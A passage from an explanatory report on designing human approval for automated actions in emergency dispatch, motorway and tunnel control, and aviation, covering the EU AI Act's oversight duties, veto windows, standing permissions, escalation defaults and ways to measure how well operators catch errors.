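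The agencies recommend that operators learn how many false alerts to expect compared with true ones, since false alarms distract staff and can lead to further mistakes. They also want staff to keep practising manual control, because people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment.

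The guidance states that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." It recommends that organisations define the roles of everyone involved, including data owners, developers and users. This avoids giving all the responsibility to the operator on duty, who may have had no influence over the software's design or the number of alerts.

### Oversight that exists only on paper

Critics of the Act worry that organisations will treat the presence of a person as proof of safety. One commentator in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said that too many people see human oversight as a panacea, although people do not always judge AI decisions well.

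If one supervisor watches software that sends 120 vehicles an hour, checking each dispatch for 30 seconds would take the whole hour and leave no time to correct anything. The supervisor might have the training, the authority and the stop button that the Act calls for, and still catch very few mistakes. Whether this counts as "effective" oversight would depend on how strictly a regulator reads the word.

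In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine the duty to make people aware of automation bias and point out that the Act gives providers and deployers unequal responsibility for reducing it. This matters in a control room because the provider designs the alert while the deployer sets staffing levels and response times, so either can undo the other's efforts to reduce the bias.

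Awareness of automation bias may not change much, because a dispatcher can know about it and still have no way to tell which recommendation is wrong. Article 14 also names only over-reliance, but dispatchers in Copenhagen sometimes failed to act on correct alerts. Warning them against trusting software too much could make that problem worse.

Regulators could get better evidence by asking deployers how often overseers catch wrong actions, how often they block correct ones and how long they take to decide. These measures determine whether human approval is worthwhile.

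### Could the rules slow useful automation?

The opposite criticism is that oversight duties will keep people involved in decisions where they do more harm than good. When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus, it said its consultations had revealed problems with implementing the Act, but it described them in general terms. There is little evidence on dispatch or traffic systems in particular, because the high-risk duties don't apply to them until December 2027.

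Article 14 gives this criticism limited support, since its text allows a system to act first. Overcautious readings are more likely to cause delay. SupraWall's *Annex III Category 2*, a vendor's page about AI in water, energy and traffic, claims that "every physical action must be HITL-gated", meaning that a human must approve it. A road authority that believed this might make an operator approve every change to a speed limit, and drivers would approach queues at full speed until the operator approved a lower limit.

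The draft guidelines could also discourage automation on roads. If the high-risk duties apply to software that changes the signals but not to software that only informs an operator, a supplier can save money by leaving the last step to a person, which would be a poor reason to add an approval step. The draft creates no such incentive in emergency dispatch, because software is high-risk whether it recommends an ambulance or sends one.

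The exemption for older systems may also slow improvements. A dispatch centre could delay a redesign that would reduce false alerts if the change brought the whole system under the new duties. Public authorities would benefit from such a delay only until their final deadline for compliance.

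## Comparing the cases and the design options

European law leaves operators largely free to choose where a person's decision should come, and in the nine cases they made very different choices.

| Case | Time budget | Reversibility | Cost of a wrong action | Reliability of the alert | Do requests arrive together? | Where people decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest alerts, Copenhagen | Very short, as survival falls by 10% a minute without CPR | Dispatcher can recall the vehicles | Vehicles unavailable to other patients | 18% of alerts true | Seldom | During the call, before action |
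| Ambulance dispatch, England | Minutes for most calls, none for a few | Dispatcher can divert a vehicle, with some loss | Next patient waits longer | Only 5% of Red 2 calls assessed within 60 seconds | Often | Before dispatch, except for a few types of call |
| AI call handling, United States | Unknown until someone hears the call | Only if the caller rings back | Missed emergency | Not published | In storms and large fires | After a transfer, or not at all if the software ends the call |
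| Public warnings | Minutes to hours | A correction is possible but can't undo injuries | Panic, lost trust | Varies with the hazard | Often with a surge of emergency calls | Before sending |
| Train braking in earthquakes | Seconds | Within minutes | Short delays | 94 of 95 events real, few dangerous to trains | Every train at once | Thresholds beforehand, restart afterwards |
| Lane closure, England | Seconds to minutes | Within seconds | Sudden merging, less respect for signals | About 95% true in 2025 | In bursts | After an automatic message, before the closure |
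| Green lights for ambulances | Seconds | Within a minute or so | Short delays on the cross street | Not measured | Occasionally | Rules beforehand |
| Freeway plans, Dallas and San Diego | Tens of minutes | Slowly | Traffic sent onto slower roads | Few plans predicted a clear gain | Seldom | Rules beforehand, then often an operator |
| Robotaxis at dark lights, San Francisco | Short once traffic builds up | None once the car is in the junction | Collision | Not published | Hundreds at once | Before crossing, but now beforehand in declared outages |

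When there are only a few seconds to act and the action is mild, people have generally decided in advance what the system will do. Trains slow, traffic lights change and speed limits drop without anyone approving each case. Operators kept the power to approve harsher actions, such as closing a lane, and slower ones, such as diverting freeway traffic.

The approval was rarely the slowest part. The sergeant in Kerr County answered within a minute, and English motorway operators need only a few seconds to turn a camera. People lost more time before anyone asked for approval, while requests waited in queues, or between the approval and the action. Valencia is the exception, because officials there debated one message for more than two hours.

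An approval step makes more sense in Copenhagen than on the trains, even though time is short in both cases and a dispatcher can recall a vehicle. Most of Copenhagen's alerts were false, and a caller starts chest compressions only if the dispatcher believes the alert, whereas a train slows whether or not anyone believes the warning. In England, waiting longer before sending an ambulance seems to have helped, because an unnecessary dispatch could take the last nearby vehicle. In San Francisco, standing still no longer looked cautious once hundreds of cars did it at the same time.

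*Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists five criteria for deciding how far to automate: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and adversarial exposure. Verifiability explains why operators still check motorway lanes, which they can see on camera, while nobody checks earthquake alerts.

Nine cases can't show how often approval helps in general. Valencia, Hawaii and San Francisco are well documented because something went wrong there, while an approval step that stops a mistake rarely leads to an inquiry.

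### Pilots who approved faulty proposals

Researchers can test approval in experiments by planting faults. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. "Management by consent" is the aviation term for approval before action. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction contained incompatible goals, and in others the aircraft's automation carried out the instruction wrongly.

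The pilots often missed the conflicts and so let the automation go ahead, especially when short of time. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation carried out an instruction, and worst when it did more than they expected.

Olson (2001) gives an example of that last problem in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*. When a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions already entered for the descent. A pilot checking that the new runway is correct may not think to check the altitudes. Similarly, a motorway operator asked to close lane 1 could check lane 1 and overlook that the same plan reopens lane 2. An approval request should therefore list everything that will change.

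Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study in which the automation loaded instructions into the aircraft's computers by itself. Pilots using it were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft then climbed, they were slow to correct it or tried the wrong remedy, such as troubleshooting an autopilot they thought was faulty. Automatic loading saved work but removed a step in which the pilots might have noticed their current altitude.

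Olson reports from a review of earlier research that people under time pressure use less of the available information, rely more on the sources they think most important, and tend to stick to one strategy. Screen layout can make this worse. In one simulator study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page that would have revealed an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

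Warning people not to trust automation too much may not solve the problem. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots' high trust in air traffic control contributed to missed conflicts, but so did low trust in the automation. The finding about low trust is surprising, because a pilot who distrusts the automation has more reason to check it. Perhaps the pilots who distrusted it understood it less well and didn't know what to look for.

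### When the machine should act without consent

An engine failure during take-off leaves almost no time to consult anyone. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below its decision speed, V1, and otherwise continue. According to *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), the pilot has one or two seconds to recognise and understand the alert, decide, and start to slow the aircraft.

Inagaki modelled this choice by comparing the expected loss after an alert when the pilot decides with the expected loss when the computer decides. In the model, the engine sensor can raise a false alert, and the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, since a burst tyre or a bird strike may feel like an engine failure. The loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances.

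According to the model, the pilot should decide well below V1, and the computer should decide close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the situation. A stopped-vehicle system could likewise ask an operator when the nearest traffic is a minute away and close the lane itself when it is ten seconds away.

Part of the pilot's difficulty comes from the wording of the alert. An "Engine failure" alert means the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1 and continue if it is above, so the pilot has to work out which applies. Inagaki's analysis showed that leaving the decision with the pilot at all times would require a display that shows "Go" or "Abort". But when he and two colleagues tested better displays, pilots' decisions were still less accurate than when authority could pass between pilot and computer.

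In nuclear plants, the choice of design also affects workload. Inagaki describes a 2001 simulation he ran with Furukawa and Niwa of the response to a ruptured steam-generator tube. They compared approval, a veto window, and action followed by a report to the operator. The veto window gave the shortest expected time to complete the sequence, while acting first and reporting afterwards put the least mental load on the operator. Inagaki doesn't explain why acting first wasn't also the fastest, but it's possibly because stopping a wrong step takes less time than undoing it. The operators were modelled, so the results depend on how well the model represents people.

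People also have to accept a system that acts without them. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, asked people to rate their trust in automation that could take safety actions without letting them intervene. Trust held up when the automation was always right but tended to fall when it was highly reliable but imperfect. Trust also fell when people disagreed with the automation and it was correct. No traffic or dispatch system is always right, so operators are likely to distrust some correct actions unless they can see the reasons for them.

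### How far these results apply to dispatchers

Recent experiments provide less evidence about approval itself. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 study of people working with imperfect aids, cites earlier research suggesting that an aid below about 70–75% reliability can be worse than no aid. It also notes that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is.

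That threshold is hard to apply to emergency calls because reliability can be measured in more than one way. Fewer than one in five Copenhagen alerts were true, but the software classified about 97% of all calls correctly. The dispatchers showed no clear harm from the alerts. An operator needs to know which kind of reliability a study measured before comparing its results with a control room.

Pilots, like dispatchers, are trained, follow procedures and work under time pressure. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, treats the quality of the operator and the time available as two main design considerations. Pilots are supposed to respond within five seconds to an instruction from their aircraft's collision-avoidance system, whereas a private motorist has had far less training and may get a collision warning only a few seconds before impact.

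A dispatcher is often listening to a frightened caller when an alert appears, and may know little about the place the call is coming from. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment met a conflict in every descent, but faults are much rarer in an ordinary week of dispatch, so a dispatcher has less reason to expect one and may miss more of them. The experiments are good evidence that trained people approve faulty proposals when they are hurried, but they don't establish the catch rate or the wrong-refusal rate for a particular control room. Neither of the two randomised trials of AI in medical dispatch compared approval designs.

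### Writing a standing permission

A standing permission suits actions that have to start before anyone could check them, or that recur so often that checking each one would take up the staff's day. An authority that wanted to close motorway lanes automatically might write one like this:

- Conditions: the radar and a camera both detect a vehicle stopped in the same live lane.
- Limits: the system may close one lane for up to 15 minutes, and may not do so if another lane is already closed.
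- Expiry: the permission lapses after six months, or immediately if the software, the cameras or the road layout changes.
- Review: staff examine every closure within a day, and the duty manager can suspend the permission at any time.

If the lane reopened automatically when the 15-minute limit ran out, drivers could hit a car that was still there. The system should instead alert an operator at the limit and keep the lane closed.

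Banks face a similar problem when they let AI agents act for them. In the working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose that every claim about an agent's reliability should have an end date and a list of changes that void it earlier, such as a new model, new tools, wider access or weaker controls. They would also reject a claim if a control appears in the documents but not in the running system. For the lane closure, somebody should switch off the camera feed in a test and confirm that the automatic closures stop.

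A standing permission usually fails because it leaves out a condition, as with the crash callers in Craighead County. Any mistake in a standing permission recurs in every similar case until someone notices it, so reviewers should look for patterns as well as judge each closure.

Staff also need the power to override the system. Olson describes a "responsibility–authority double bind", in which a person is responsible for a system but can't take all the actions needed to control it. A motorway operator who is accountable for a wrong closure should be able to reopen the lane from the same screen, without first finding out which component closed it.

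### How long a veto window should be

A veto window works best when acting is usually right, a short wait is tolerable, and someone is likely to be watching. Its length should depend on how quickly a person can recognise a mistake. McBride, Rogers and Fisk, in *Understanding human management of automation errors*, divide handling an error into detecting, understanding and correcting it. An operator who has noticed the announcement may still need time to find the right camera and interpret the picture.

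The calculation below uses the lane-closure figures from the start, with 80% of proposals correct, 10 units of harm from a wrong closure and 0.05 from each second of delay. The share of wrong closures that the operator stops is invented, and the calculation assumes for now that the operator never stops a correct one.

| Length of window | Wrong closures stopped | Harm prevented per proposal | Harm from delay per proposal | Net gain |
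|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5% | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 10 seconds | 30% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 20 seconds | 75% | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 30 seconds | 88% | 1.76 | 1.20 | 0.56 |
| 40 seconds | 92% | 1.84 | 1.60 | 0.24 |

The best of these windows is 20 seconds. Each additional second adds a loss of 0.04 units per proposal, so it is worthwhile only if it lets the operator stop at least another 2% of the wrong closures. A five-second window is worse than none, because it delays every closure and gives the operator almost no chance to stop a wrong one.

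These gains are easy to lose. If the operator wrongly vetoes one correct closure in a thousand, the gain from the 20-second window falls from 0.70 to 0.30. If the operator is looking at the screen for only half the alerts, the window does slightly more harm than good even with no wrong vetoes, because the delay applies whether or not anyone is watching. A "go now" button would recover some of the delay when the operator can see at once that the closure is correct.

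Operators also have to decide how soon to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this decision in future air traffic control, where controllers would let aircraft choose their own paths and manage only the exceptions. An operator who vetoes early may lack good evidence of a mistake, but waiting for better evidence may leave too little time to act. A control room can make this decision easier by writing down what justifies a veto, such as a clear view of an empty lane.

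When there is no time for a veto, the system can still announce an action just before carrying it out. Inagaki (2016) places this at level 6.5 of the ten-level automation scale, between allowing time for a veto and telling people afterwards. The announcement doesn't let anyone stop the action, but it may prevent an operator from mistaking the action for a fault.

### Deputies and time-out defaults

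A system that requires approval before acting needs a plan for when the approver is busy, asleep or on another call. A request can go to the duty operator, pass to a named deputy after a set time, and then trigger a default if neither responds. The deputy has to know about the role, have the same screens and work the same hours. Assigning requests to "the supervisor" is a poor choice if there are two supervisors, because each might leave the request to the other.

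If the duty operator misses one request in ten and the deputy misses one in ten of those passed on, one request in a hundred reaches the default. The default matters most during a surge, when both may be overwhelmed. If each then misses half of the requests they receive, a quarter of all requests will reach the default.

Each stage of escalation also uses part of the time budget. With the tunnel's 45-second budget, the operator and the deputy could have 15 seconds each, leaving a 15-second margin. Adding a director and a minister would leave none of them time to check anything. In Valencia, the minister could not reach the regional president for more than an hour, and nobody had set a time after which the officials present should decide without the president.

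When no one responds, the system should default to the action with the lower expected harm, given the evidence at that moment. In the lane-closure example, it should close the lane unless the chance of a real obstruction is below about 2%. Combat aircraft with automatic ground-collision avoidance use a similar default. Inagaki explains that the computer issues a warning to pull up and takes over if the pilot doesn't respond. It has to treat silence as consent because a pilot who has fainted can't approve a rescue.

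Hsu and colleagues observe that when an agent handles a task alone and asks for help only when uncertain, the risk lies in the handoff. For agents that act without approval, they want a tested safe state for when the system can't continue. Dispatch centres and robotaxi companies should likewise test their defaults by leaving requests unanswered in a drill.

### Mild action first

Graded autonomy lets a system start helping before there is enough evidence to justify a stronger action. English motorways already work this way: a message appears automatically, and an operator then approves a lane closure. Graded autonomy suits emergencies in which the mild action is of some use by itself. The main risk is that people treat the mild action as sufficient. An operator who sees that the message is up may deal with other alerts first, even though drivers still don't know which lane to leave.

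The grades can also change with the workload. The US Navy's Aegis combat system has a mode that automates everything in weapon delivery except pressing the fire button, which an operator does, and a fully automatic mode for attacks that leave too little time for an operator to act. A motorway system could likewise require approval normally and switch to a veto window when more than ten requests are waiting.

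The busiest person in the room may be the worst one to rely on to make that switch. Inagaki describes experiments from the 1990s in which, when the workload could change abruptly, people gained less from automation if they had to switch it on themselves. Tired people were also less likely to switch it on when they should have. These findings favour an automatic switch, provided it doesn't keep changing back. In another experiment, a task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance. The motorway system could therefore wait until the number of outstanding requests has stayed below three for ten minutes before it returns to approval.

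Designers can also hold back alerts that would only distract. During take-off, some airliners delay the fire bell until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet or until about 25 seconds after V1. A control room dealing with a tunnel fire could similarly hold back requests about signs that need cleaning.

### A tunnel fire from alarm to suppression

A road tunnel could combine all these designs. The tunnel in this example has warning signs, entrance signals and water sprays to suppress fires. All the numbers are invented.

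| Seconds after the alarm | Action | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signs warn drivers of a fire and lower the speed limit | Standing permission |
| 1 | The operator's screen shows the right camera, announces that the entrance will close in ten seconds, and asks whether to start the sprays | Veto window and approval request |
| 11 | Entrance signals turn red unless the operator has stopped them | End of the veto window |
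| 31 | The request about the sprays also goes to a named deputy | Escalation |
| 61 | The sprays start near the alarm if heat and smoke sensors both still indicate a fire, and otherwise the request stays open | Time-out default |

The warning appears immediately because it does little harm if the alarm is false. The sprays need approval because sudden water could startle drivers who are still moving and make it harder for them to see. An operator can check whether the cars nearby have stopped and whether the fire is where the sensors indicate. But a fire can grow in the meantime, so the system doesn't wait indefinitely for approval when two kinds of sensor agree.

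It is less clear whether the ten-second veto window is worthwhile. Suppose a group of such tunnels has 100 alarms a year, of which ten are real fires, and 1,000 vehicles an hour enter each tunnel. If the operator uses the window to stop 54 of the 90 needless closures (60%), and each would have lasted three minutes, drivers spend about 68 fewer vehicle-hours waiting a year. Across the ten real fires, the window lets in a total of about 28 more vehicles.

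Few people would send 28 vehicles towards a fire to save 68 hours of queuing. The window makes sense only if closing the entrance is dangerous, for example because drivers brake suddenly at a red signal. If the two kinds of harm are equally serious, the window is justified only if the chance that a needless closure hurts someone is more than about half the chance that someone is hurt in each additional vehicle sent towards the fire. A tunnel with a slow, well-lit approach should probably close its entrance at once and let the operator reopen it.

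If the authority keeps the window, a veto should apply only to the evidence available when the operator made it. When another sensor detects the fire, the countdown should start again. The software should also act when an operator's actions contradict each other. Inagaki describes the 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, in which the pilots tried to climb away from a mountain but had left the speed brakes out. He argues that automatically retracting the brakes could have prevented the crash. An operator who vetoes the closure and then starts the sprays has almost certainly forgotten about the entrance, so the system should close it.

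The 60-second limit for the sprays is stricter than the standard for stopped vehicles on English motorways, where operators must classify 95% of alerts within 90 seconds. A control room that barely met that standard could let the sprays start by default in many fires. The authority would have to replace these invented times with results from its own drills and check them against the tunnel standards that apply in its country.

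### What an operator should measure

Approval time should run from the moment the system detects the event until the action takes effect. Timing that starts only when someone opens the request leaves out the time the request sat unopened, which is often the longest part.

The median response time describes an ordinary request, but people are more likely to be hurt when the response is slow. If staff answer 90 of 100 requests in ten seconds and five in a minute, and never answer the other five, the median is ten seconds and the average for answered requests is under 13. But with a time budget of 45 seconds, ten of the 100 decisions come too late or not at all. A report that drops unanswered requests would leave out half of these ten.

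A control room should also record how often people refuse requests and check whether each refusal was right. A refusal rate near zero could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking. Hsu and colleagues suggest examining approval logs for reflexive acceptance. If an operator regularly approves closures two seconds after the request appears, but the camera image takes three seconds to load, the operator is approving them without seeing the image.

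Wrong refusals are harder to count because they should be rare. In the lane-closure example, whether a 30-second approval was worthwhile depended on whether the rate of wrong refusals was 0.1% or 0.3%. In 3,000 correct closures, those rates would mean about three or nine wrong refusals. A small control room might need years to collect that many cases, so several should pool their records.

Supervisors can check how often staff catch wrong proposals by mixing in test proposals they know to be wrong, while blocking the tests from reaching any sign or vehicle. If staff catch 90 of 100 tests, their true catch rate is probably between about 83% and 94%. The tests should be infrequent, or staff will start looking for them and do better than usual. Supervisors also shouldn't plant them during a real emergency.

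Operators may catch planted errors more easily than the system's own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring this by dividing a checker's miss rate on the system's own errors by its miss rate on independently planted errors. If operators miss 30% of the system's errors but only 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is three, and tests with planted errors make approval look safer than it is. This could happen because a blurred picture misleads both the software and the operator, or because the operator reads the software's verdict before looking at the picture. Asking operators to judge some pictures without seeing the verdict would help distinguish these explanations.

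Questionnaires about trust can't replace these measurements. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) note in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a US Army report, that it is unclear how closely the trust people report matches their actual use of automation. An operator may sincerely say that she checks every alert when, according to the log, she checks half.

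Surges need their own test, because good results on quiet days are weak evidence of how the system will perform during a blackout or a flood. A control room can replay a recorded burst of alerts on a training system, hide a few real emergencies among them, and increase the load until responses start to exceed the time budget. The system should switch to its surge settings before the real workload reaches that level.
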